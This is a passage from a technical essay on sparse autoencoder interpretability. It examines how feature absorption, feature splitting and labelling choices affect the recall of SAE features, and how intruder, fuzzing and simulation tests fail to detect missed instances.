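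On random stretches of protein, the prediction's median correlation was 0.08 for the context-restricted features, as low as it should be, and 0.68 for the graded ones. A widely used version of the score mixes five of the feature's strongest examples with five random ones, which raised the median for the context-restricted features to 0.47. For comparison, GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 average about 0.15. A description that is wrong about more than four fifths of an amino acid's occurrences can therefore get what looks like an excellent score, because half of the sample comes from places where the feature fires. The random half corrects for this only if it contains enough occurrences where the feature does not fire.

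### How far this generalises

These results come from one model, one layer and one judge. The SAE activates 256 of its 2,048 features on each residue, which is much denser than most SAEs for language models. Jedryszek and Crook chose the range of rarely firing features after an earlier comparison had found nothing. They also came up with residue precision and the two groups of features while looking at the same 141 features they then used to test them. They disclose this and call the comparisons exploratory.

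The prompt is a bigger worry. It tells the judge to start from the simplest explanation, "the literal amino-acid identity", before considering anything more complex, which probably makes the judge rely on identity more than it otherwise would. The researchers tried other wordings, but only on control features that detect a single amino acid, so those trials can't show whether a different prompt would get the judge to use context. No person took the test either. Paulo and Belrose found close agreement between people and a language model (a rank correlation of 0.83 over 105 features in the published version of their study), but that agreement might not hold for protein sequences, which are much less familiar to most people than English text.

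These limits mostly affect the claim that the judge relied on identity. Because of how the trials are built, none of them checks whether the feature failed to fire where it should have, and a better prompt or a human judge would not change that.

### Audits of related tests

There seems to be no comparable audit of an intruder test on language or vision features. For language, the closest is *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), which examines *fuzzing*, a test in which a judge reads a description of a feature and decides whether the highlighted tokens in a text fit it. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, Chen compared stored verdicts from language-model judges with a rule that only counts highlights. Texts where the feature didn't fire had 3.6 highlights on average, compared with 1.9 where it did. When given the number of highlights used in the non-firing texts, the rule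 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on firing and non-firing texts) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the judges. On 500 other features, a version of the rule without that information scored 0.902, and the judges scored 0.844.

Chen then rebuilt the texts so that the highlights no longer revealed the intruder. The counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001, so it had evidently not been using the cue. This is a good reason not to give too much weight to the blind rule's narrow win on Boltz-1. The 150 matched trials matter more, because in those trials the cue disappeared and the judge's accuracy fell by more than half.

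Language models may well have their own version of the identity problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had randomized. In many settings the features got fuzzing scores close to those of features from trained models, and they tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens. A test that rewards features for always firing on the same token would easily pass them. But Heap and colleagues did not run an intruder test or measure recall.

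In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) examined a test for vision models in which people choose which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which should have left people guessing. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, where chance is 50%. They could use the least activating images to work out what the unit was not about and eliminate the wrong answer. People can therefore do better than chance on this test with almost no information about what activates the unit, let alone about what it misses.

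Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, come closer to the question of missed instances, though they audit scores for descriptions. In their example, a neuron that fires on pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the dogs and the cat, and "animal" fits those three pictures as well as "pet" does. As an animal detector, the neuron has perfect precision but misses half of the animals. Oikarinen and colleagues call the perfect score recall because they are scoring the description, not the neuron. They checked 18 metrics on vision and language models to see whether the score drops when the concept becomes too broad or too narrow. Scores based only on highly activating inputs were among those that failed.

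## How does feature absorption leave gaps in a coherent feature?

A feature can fail to fire on some examples of its concept because another feature already represents the concept in those examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this *feature absorption*. Its main example is a feature that fires on words starting with S but not on "short". The SAE has another feature for the word "short", and that feature also encodes that the word starts with S.

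Absorption arises when one concept (the child) never occurs without another (the parent). "Short" is a child of "starts with S", because the word always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues attribute the gap to the sparsity penalty.

### Why absorption lowers the training loss

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors in the model's activation space. $p$ represents "starts with S", and $c$ represents whatever distinguishes "short" from other S-words. If we ignore everything else the model represents, the activation is $p + c$ on "short" and $p$ on other S-words.

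Two features can represent this in two ways. They can point along $p$ and $c$, in which case both fire on "short". Or the first can stay at $p$ while the second points along the sum, $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. Then the second feature can rebuild "short" alone:

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c$$

| On the word "short" | Separate features | Absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
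| Activation of the S feature | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the "short" feature | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Number of active features (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The two solutions are identical on other S-words, so absorption gives a lower loss for any sparsity penalty above zero, whether the penalty is on the sum of activations or the number of active features. The loss has no term that rewards the S feature for firing on every S-word.

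The S feature also needs an encoder that outputs zero on "short". The weights $p - c$ do this, since $(p-c)\cdot p = 1$ but $(p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 0$. The feature's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so a researcher who looked only at the decoder would think the S feature was perfect.

Training changes weights in small steps, so it matters whether a little absorption is already better than none. Suppose the "short" feature takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent direction. The S feature's activation on "short" drops to $1-\delta$, the other feature's rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the L1 cost is

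$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so every step towards full absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, and the penalty then falls from 2 to 1. The smaller drop is closer to practice, because standard SAE training keeps decoder directions at a fixed length, as Karvonen and colleagues note. Partial absorption does not lower a penalty on the number of active features, however, because the count stays at 2 until the S feature is completely silent.

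### A toy model where the right answer is known

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of whichever directions were present. One direction, which later became the parent, was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three was present in 5%. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty recovered them perfectly.

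They then let one of the rarer directions, the child, occur only together with the parent, still in 5% of inputs. In the newly trained SAE, the parent's feature no longer fired when the child was present, and the child's feature pointed along the sum of the two directions. The features for the two unrelated directions were as clean as before. As a detector of the parent, the parent's feature now does the following:

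| Share of all inputs | Parent present | Parent absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature fires | 20% | 0% |
| Feature silent | 5% | 75% |

Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

This feature would get a close to perfect score on an intruder test, because every firing example contains the parent. The toy parent is so common that one silent input in 16 is a missed instance, but a judge who guessed whenever the intruder was a missed instance and got every other trial right would still score 95%. The judge might even spot those intruders without guessing, as with the labrador among the pugs, because every missed instance contains the child and no firing example does.

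The child's feature would pass too, since it fires on every occurrence of the child and nowhere else, so a researcher could test both features and find nothing wrong with either.

Real concepts are not always present at the same strength, so Chanin and colleagues also let the parent's strength vary. This produced what they call *partial absorption*:

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent's feature | Child's feature |
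| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These activations fit the formula above with $\delta$ at about 0.78. Whenever the child's feature fires, it adds the parent direction at a strength of roughly 0.78, and the parent's feature supplies the rest. When the parent's strength is only 0.75, the child's feature already covers it, so the parent's feature doesn't fire. The recall of the parent's feature therefore depends heavily on the firing threshold. It catches two of the three inputs that contain both parent and child if any activation above zero counts, but none of them if the threshold is 0.25.

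Absorption can also happen when the hierarchy is not strict. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 if both were present and at 1.00 if the parent was alone.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption without an L1 penalty, in a *batch TopK* SAE, which fixes the average number of active features per input across a batch, here at two. The data had twelve directions: ten independent ones, each present in 15% of inputs, a parent present in 40%, and a child present in 60% of the inputs that contained the parent. An average input therefore contained 2.14 directions, slightly more than the two features allowed. If the parent's feature doesn't activate when the child is present, the average number of features needed drops to 1.90, which leaves enough active features for the other directions.

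### The word "short" in Gemma 2

The real example comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Chanin and colleagues prompted it with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's labelled activations at the new word. The probe for S gives a direction for "starts with S" without using an SAE, so they could look for the SAE feature that best matched it.

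In an SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 was the best match for words that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.81, so its recall could have been as low as 68% if its precision was perfect. The feature fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT".

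Feature 1085 adds about as much of the S direction on "short" as feature 6510 adds on the words it catches, although 1085 doesn't look related to spelling at first. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. That is only about a fifth of the similarity for 6510, but 1085 fires about five times as strongly.

To test whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active feature in turn by setting it to zero. They measured how much the model's score for the letter S dropped relative to its average score for the other letters. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the output. Removing feature 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while removing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5.

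Feature 1085 also carries whatever else the model represents about "short", and the model might have been using that to identify the first letter. The researchers therefore removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation. Zeroing the rest of the feature had no significant effect, so for this word the model gets the first letter from the small part of feature 1085 that points along the probe.

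A gap like this can have an ordinary cause, because a feature for a single word can carry everything the model represents about that word. Chanin and colleagues think feature 1085 has probably absorbed other concepts besides spelling. But the gap looks arbitrary to a researcher who examines only feature 6510, and they have to know about feature 1085 to make sense of it. If "short" were the intruder among "sand", "seven", "silver" and "sun", a judge would have no reason to pick it, except perhaps for where the highlights fell.

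### How to measure absorption

To find out how common this is, Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate*. For each letter they proceed as follows:

1. Find the letter's main features. Start with the one that predicts the letter best, and add another for as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for feature splitting, where several features share a letter between them.
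2. Collect the words on which all the main features are silent but which the probe classifies correctly. If there are more than 200, take a random 200 and estimate from those.
3. Estimate how much removing each active feature would affect the model's answer, using a faster approximation to the ablation above.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

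The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose these cut-offs by inspecting cases, and they say that any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well in the last step. The cosine cut-off is weak by itself. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity about 0.02 above or below zero, so roughly one random feature in nine would pass. The cosine cut-off serves mainly as a filter that takes little compute, and the real evidence comes from the ablation.

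They found absorption by this measure in every SAE they tested, including the hundreds that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 2B and smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

They say the rate is probably an underestimate for two reasons. It counts only cases with one dominant absorbing feature, so it leaves out words where several features absorb together. It also requires that the main features not fire at all, so it leaves out partial absorption. The second omission matters less for recall, at least if any activation above zero counts as firing, because a feature that fires weakly has not missed the instance.

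The rate also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer, so removing a feature at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the feature has absorbed anything. A rate of zero in these layers would not be evidence against absorption, which Chanin and colleagues believe continues there.

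Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure for SAEBench, following variations that Chanin and colleagues had suggested. They do not use ablation. They measure how much each active feature adds along the probe's direction, which works at any layer. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main features and $A$ the total contribution of the other features that point towards the probe. If the main features account for less of the probe's direction than the model's activation contains, the score for that word is

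$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

Otherwise the score is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly. In the toy example where parent and child both have strength 1.00, the parent's feature contributes 0.22 and the child's contributes 0.78, so the score is 0.78. The original measure would not count this case.

The new score is more sensitive but less informative about missed instances. Karvonen and colleagues leave the benchmark's settings for excluding small or weakly related contributions at their most permissive values, so any number of features can count as absorbing, however little each one adds. Some of what they add may be chance overlap with the probe, and contributions that point away from the probe do not offset that overlap.

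Measures of partial and full absorption can differ widely. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports both for an SAE trained on Mistral-7B, another open language model. On the first-letter task, the average fraction absorbed was 66.1%. Full absorption, where all the main features fell below the activation threshold and another feature carried a substantial part of the letter's direction, occurred in 17.0% of cases. Treating the 66.1% as the share of missed instances would overstate the problem almost fourfold.

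### Other reasons a feature misses an instance

A feature can appear silent because of the researcher's threshold rather than absorption. This was the case for many of the glycines that the glycine feature in Boltz-1 seemed to miss.

The offset in a feature's encoder acts as a threshold, and some SAEs also set any activation below a learned cut-off to zero. If a word contains only a little of the S direction, the S feature may stay at zero even though no other feature carries that direction, so the reconstruction loses it. TopK SAEs can also lose the direction when the S feature's score is positive but at least *k* other features score higher. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *rank interference*.

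A feature with a ReLU encoder fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that a single such feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's instances from everything else. Otherwise, the feature must miss some instances or fire on inputs that lack the concept, even without a sparsity penalty.

Checking the reconstruction along the probe's direction helps distinguish absorption from a threshold effect or competition between features. If the S direction is present in the reconstruction while the S feature is inactive, other features must be supplying it, which suggests absorption. If the direction is missing, a threshold or competition is more likely. Lowering the threshold can also help distinguish them. In the two-direction example, the S feature's encoder gives exactly zero on "short", so no positive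 threshold would recover it.

The original absorption rate does not separate the remaining misses by cause. If a missed word fails the rate's criteria, several features may have absorbed it together, or the SAE may have lost its S direction. Subtracting the absorption rate from the share of missed words therefore doesn't give the share missed because of thresholds.

The model may also fail to represent the concept on some inputs. Both absorption measures exclude most of these cases by counting only words that the probe gets right. That is a fair way to evaluate the SAE, but recall measured against the actual spelling would include these cases.

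### HiPACE and a different meaning of absorption

In the simple case above, absorption costs nothing in reconstruction, so there is no minimum penalty at which it starts to pay. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, do derive such a minimum, but for something else that they also call absorption. They consider a family such as fruit, with a shared direction $v$ of length one. Each child (apple, banana, pear) consists of $v$ plus a direction of its own, scaled by $\alpha$. Suppose $k$ children are present and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Using one feature per child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no reconstruction error. Using one fruit feature for all of them costs only $\lambda$, but loses the children's own directions, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single feature is at least as cheap when

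$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four.

When child features merge into the parent, the fruit feature fires on every fruit, but the SAE no longer represents which fruit it was. In absorption, as with "short", the parent's feature does not fire and the child's feature represents both. Merging and absorption also differ when only one child is present, as with the input "short". The HiPACE boundary is then infinite, so merging is never beneficial, while the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe is beneficial at any penalty above zero.

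Zhang, Yuan and colleagues state in an appendix that their theorem does not predict features that skip subsets of their concept. They attribute that pattern to the dynamics of L1 training. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the batch TopK toy model, where absorption appeared without an L1 penalty.

The evidence for the boundary is mixed. It matched 30 synthetic settings to within 15%, but that check compared the two strategies directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. SAEs trained on synthetic data matched the prediction closely in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160m, a small language model, the preregistered test failed, with a correlation of +0.41 instead of the required −0.6 or lower. A measure developed after that failure, based on the decoder directions of whole word families and fixed before it was applied to new families, gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers.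 This is reasonable support for a link between the theory and the structure of the dictionary, but it doesn't show how many instances a parent's feature misses.

### Is there absorption beyond spelling?

Researchers study first letters largely because anyone can read the correct label off the word. The argument about sparsity should apply to any hierarchy, which Karvonen and colleagues illustrate with "pig" and "mammal" or "India" and "Asia". However, measurements outside spelling are fewer and harder to interpret.

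In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from three image encoders. They had no labelled hierarchy, so they built one from the features, linking two as parent and child if the parent usually fired when the child did. In a standard TopK SAE, the parent's activation was often weaker than the child's even within these pairs, and the two strengths were poorly correlated. They call this *soft* absorption, as opposed to *hard* absorption, where the parent doesn't fire. For instance, a feature for tennis might fire less strongly as a feature for tennis rackets fires more strongly.

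Grandien and colleagues' method cannot show how common hard absorption is. It never links a parent to a child if the parent fails to fire on most of the child's firings, so it excludes the worst cases. Weak correlations can also have causes other than absorption. Grandien and colleagues give the example of eggs, which the model may recognise with more confidence than it recognises that they came from a chicken. They did not run ablations to rule this out.

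The most direct evidence in language comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who measured absorption for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, as they occur in ordinary text. They trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small. These are the results for the batch TopK version, averaged over three training runs:

| | Average fraction absorbed | Full absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
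| First letters | 25.3% | 21.4% |
| Ten concept families | 55.2% | 29.6% |

So absorption does not seem to be limited to spelling. The rows are only loosely comparable, because the first-letter benchmark tests single words and the other test uses running text. The results also vary between runs. For an ordinary TopK SAE, the fraction for concept families averaged 52.7%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

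A larger difficulty is that some of these families are tiny. There are only seven days of the week, and an SAE with 24,576 features can easily give each day its own feature. If it has no general feature for days of the week, the measure will still select a few features as the main ones, perhaps those for Monday and Friday, and may then count Tuesday as absorbed. But each day's feature may be complete, and there is no general feature that could have a gap.

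## Is a split feature incomplete, or does it track a narrower concept?

A researcher who mistook a complete Monday feature for a general day-of-the-week feature would measure a recall of about one in seven. Researchers call it *feature splitting* when several features divide a concept like this, each covering a recognisable part. Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe it, using SAEs trained on a one-layer language model.

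Bricken and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. In an SAE with 512 features, a single feature seems to fire on all base64 text. In an SAE with 4,096 features, three features together seem to cover the same text. The researchers had been studying one of the three and wanted to know why it didn't fire on all base64. It turned out to prefer letters, while a second feature preferred digits. They saw no obvious pattern in the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

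The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token that holds a single digit is never followed by another digit. Accordingly, the digit feature supports digits as the next token much less than the letter feature does. This split therefore tracks a difference that affects the model's predictions. Such evidence is not always available. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no study establishing that the features from a split reported in GPT-2 Small have distinct causal roles.

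### Lowercase and uppercase L

Chanin and colleagues found a simpler split in Gemma 2 2B. In a layer 0 SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105, two features align with the linear probe for "starts with L". Judging by their strongest examples, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on those with an uppercase "L".

To see what this does to recall, take an invented sample of 20,000 tokens, of which 700 start with a lowercase l and 300 with an uppercase L, and assume that each feature handles its own case perfectly:

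| | Feature 7112 | Feature 7657 | Either feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens on which it fires | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Precision for "starts with L" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall for "starts with L" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |
| F1 for "starts with L" | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Recall for its own case | 1 | 1 | n/a |

Chanin and colleagues detect splits with *k-sparse probing*, which measures how well a classifier can do with only *k* of the SAE's features. They first train a probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They then take the *k* features with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone. If increasing *k* by one raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra feature as part of a split. Adding a second feature raises F1 sharply for L but barely changes it for N. They chose 0.03 after seeing that splits like the one for L raised F1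 by 0.05 to 0.1.

The threshold sets a minimum size for a split. If the first feature has perfect precision and recall $r$, and the second supplies everything the first misses, F1 rises by

$$1 - \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

This is more than 0.03 only if the first feature misses at least about 6% of the concept. A feature for the single word "short" adds far too little to "starts with S" to count, but a large absorbing feature would count. In the toy model of absorption, the parent's feature had a recall of 0.8, so adding the child's feature would raise F1 by 0.11. This would count as a split under the probing test, and the absorption rate would be zero because at least one of the two features fires on every occurrence of the parent.

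Jumps close to the threshold may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For the standard probing test with one feature, two scores had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. Those scores are accuracies on other tasks, so the 0.035 figure doesn't apply exactly to F1 on first letters.

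### Where splitting shades into absorption

Zhang, Lin and colleagues define a split by comparing two SAEs. A broad feature in the smaller SAE has split if several narrower features in the larger one together fire on about the same inputs, with barely any overlap between them. In absorption, by contrast, the broad feature remains but fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

For someone reading a feature's examples, a useful way to tell a narrower concept from an incomplete feature is whether a short description predicts the misses. "Starts with a lowercase l" predicts exactly which L-words feature 7112 will miss, but "starts with S" gives no reason to expect a miss on "short". *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on every female name except Lily, because another feature specialises in Lily.

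An intruder test does not distinguish an incomplete feature, or one that tracks a narrower concept, from a complete one. In the invented sample, only 1.6% of the tokens on which feature 7112 does not activate start with an uppercase L.

Some features fit both descriptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many widths on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In each of three of these SAEs, they took the feature that best represented the prefix "a" and measured its recall on four longer prefixes:

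| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, three other features cover most cases of "ab", "ap" and "as". Their decoder directions each contain part of the general "a" direction, as in absorption. But the general feature's gaps also follow an easily stated boundary, since it rarely activates when the second letter has its own feature.

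Whether the parts of a split count as different features depends on how one compares them. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse an idealised split in which the narrower features divide up the inputs of the broad one and all keep its decoder direction. They are all the same feature when compared by decoder direction, but any two of the narrower features have an activation similarity of zero because they never fire together. Each narrower feature's activation similarity to the broad feature is the square root of its share of the broad feature's total squared activation. In the L example, this similarity would be 0.84 for lowercase and 0.55 for uppercase if all activations were equally strong.

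### Recall needs an independent concept

Every feature that ever fires has perfect precision and recall for the concept "whatever this feature fires on", even if it fires on a random handful of tokens. Recall is therefore informative only if something other than the feature determines where the concept occurs.

Researchers sometimes define a concept by when a feature fires. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) introduces Concept Splitting, which trains an SAE on a model's internal representation of a concept that people have already labelled. Each SAE feature then defines a new sub-concept, and only examples that activate the feature get that sub-concept's label. This is a sensible way to look for finer distinctions, but a feature can't miss an instance of a sub-concept defined by its own activations. A miss becomes possible only once someone looks at the examples that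 activate the feature most strongly and names the sub-concept.

The simplest independent reference is a rule, such as checking a word's first letter, but rules for other concepts can be wrong. The rule that Bricken and colleagues used for DNA accepted only the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected sequences with a space in them, such as "TGG AGT". In nearly all the sampled cases where the rule and their DNA feature disagreed, the feature was right. Their rule for base64 was too broad because it also accepted hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature. They think this is mostly why the rule's correlation with the base64 feature was only 0.38. A rule that is too strict makes a feature's precision look worse than it is, and a rule that is too broad makes its recall look worse.

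Human annotators can label things that no simple rule captures, like the wing colours and belly patterns in the bird photographs that Klotz and colleagues used. However, somebody has to choose the list of attributes beforehand, and a feature that tracks a finer distinction than any on the list will appear to have low recall.

A researcher can also read the feature's examples, name the concept, and look for other instances of it. Tian and colleagues point out that if the feature doesn't fire on one of those instances, the problem could be either the name or the feature. When they added automatically written descriptions to the prompt for generating test passages, the features fired on fewer of the passages, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

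So they left out the description and asked only for passages resembling the firing examples. They compare this to having a perfect explanation, one precise enough to produce indistinguishable examples but "nothing broader". To check the resemblance, they gave human raters 62 generated passages on which the features had not fired, unlabeled and mixed with other passages. The raters called 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the firing examples, compared with 83% of passages on which the features fired. An overly broad description can't explain misses like these. But as with the passages about pugs, the method would presumably treat feature 7112 as complete.

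Synthetic data avoid labelling errors. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies, and scores the precision and recall of each SAE feature against the known feature that matches it best. Using the best match still favours the SAE feature. If the data contained both "starts with L" and "starts with a lowercase l", feature 7112 would match the second and get perfect scores for precision and recall.

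Whoever builds the synthetic data also has to decide which features it contains. Chanin, who used the same data to check other benchmarks, assumes that some human concepts correspond to combinations of a model's features, and suggests that "is letter L" might be "is capital L or is lowercase L". If Gemma represents the letter this way, the split features are the model's own units, and "starts with L" is a category that people impose on them. But this is an assumption of the simulation, not something Chanin found in a language model.

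### Is there one right level of detail?

If SAEs converged on a single natural level of detail, that level could supply the reference concept. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited width would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller SAEs summarise clusters of them. If so, the three base64 features are closer to the true features than the single one is.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique, complete set of indivisible features. In one experiment, they added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the feature mostly duplicated what was already there. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2 Small, 657, including one for the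 phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. So a smaller SAE leaves some things out completely and summarises others.

They then tested whether features can be divided further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. This *meta-SAE* reconstructed 49,152 features from 2,304 components, using about four for each. It split the Albert Einstein feature into components that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The rugby feature's components included words starting with R, much as the "short" feature carries "starts with S". Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the components explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the features are not simply sums of their components.

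Their explanation is that sparsity favours combined features. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can use six features and activate two for each input, or use nine combined features, such as "blue square", and activate one. If all nine combinations are equally common, the "blue square" feature has a recall of one third for "blue", and no other feature in that SAE does better. It would be odd to call the feature a faulty detector of blue when it tracks blue squares. Leask and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct width and that researchers should choose one to suit their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

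Peng and colleagues disagree with the more general claim. They argue that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, larger SAEs with the right sparsity should recover more of them, including both parents and children. About 70% of the feature directions in their SAEs of width 4,096 had a close match in every larger SAE they trained. The general "a" feature also regained its recall at the largest width.

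The SAEs in that comparison differed in sparsity as well as width. The one with 2,048 features could activate 32 of them on each text, and the largest could activate 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width, the dip in the middle disappeared, so they suspect that splitting comes mostly from sparsity that is too tight. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues used had an L0 of 35 to 44 at every width, so perhaps they were too sparse to keep the general features, though nobody has shown this. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and an L0 that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for another.

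I don't think either result makes feature 7112 defective, because even the atomic theory allows narrow features.

Grandien and colleagues require a good hierarchy of features to have both parents and children, with the parent active whenever one of its children is. Cao and colleagues describe an SAE that has features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. By Grandien and colleagues' standard, the comma feature is fine, and the problem is that the dictionary lacks a general punctuation feature. Splitting can also be an improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a muddled feature for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

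### A wrong label or a faulty feature?

Low recall often shows only that the label is wrong. This is true of feature 7112 if its label is "starts with L", and of the base64 feature that fires mostly on letters. It may also be true of the Boltz-1 feature that fires mainly on histidines in the HRD motif. A better label removes most of the misses in all three cases.

The gap at "short" is harder to remove. Compare the two features under different references, supposing that the S feature misses only that word:

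| What fixes the concept | Recall of feature 7112 | Recall of the S feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First letter, ignoring case | 70% | Just under 100% |
| First letter and case | 100% | Just under 100% |
| Resemblance to firing examples | About 100% | About 100%, unless a test passage uses "short" |
| Whatever the feature fires on | 100% | 100% |

The S feature has higher recall for its letter than the L feature, but only the S feature's misses would remain whatever ordinary label it was given. Chanin and colleagues accordingly regard splits like the one for L as "not necessarily problematic" and absorbed exceptions as a failure.

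A label can be made to fit perfectly by listing exceptions, as in "starts with S, except 'short'", but it gets longer with each exception. If a feature missed 100 of 1,000 S-words with no pattern, specifying which 100 would take about 464 bits, or nearly half a bit per word. Restricting the label to lowercase words adds only one condition, however many words there are. The more exceptions a label has to list, the closer it comes to just restating which words the feature fires on.

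One practical check is to work out the label from half of the words that have the concept, then use it to predict the feature's firings on the other half. "Lowercase" would carry over to L-words that the researcher had not looked at, while a list of missed S-words would not help predict the rest. The halves have to contain different words, because if they were only different passages, the same exceptions would turn up in both and the list would look like a good label.

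Some cases are borderline. The main Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied was silent on five sampled instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The short label "Arabic script apart from the definite article" might well predict further misses. But hardly anyone would think of it from the firing examples, and a researcher looking for all the Arabic in a text would still need the second feature.

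## Do tests built on written descriptions catch missed instances?

Tests that score a written description of a feature could catch missed instances, because a description such as "Arabic script" lets someone look for Arabic without consulting the feature. An intruder test never names what the firing examples share, so it doesn't provide anything to look for. Whether description-based tests do catch missed instances depends on where their texts come from, and most use the same two sources as the intruder test, the feature's firings and random text.

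### What each test samples

The oldest of these tests is simulation, which *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activation on every token. Each neuron's score came from ten texts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

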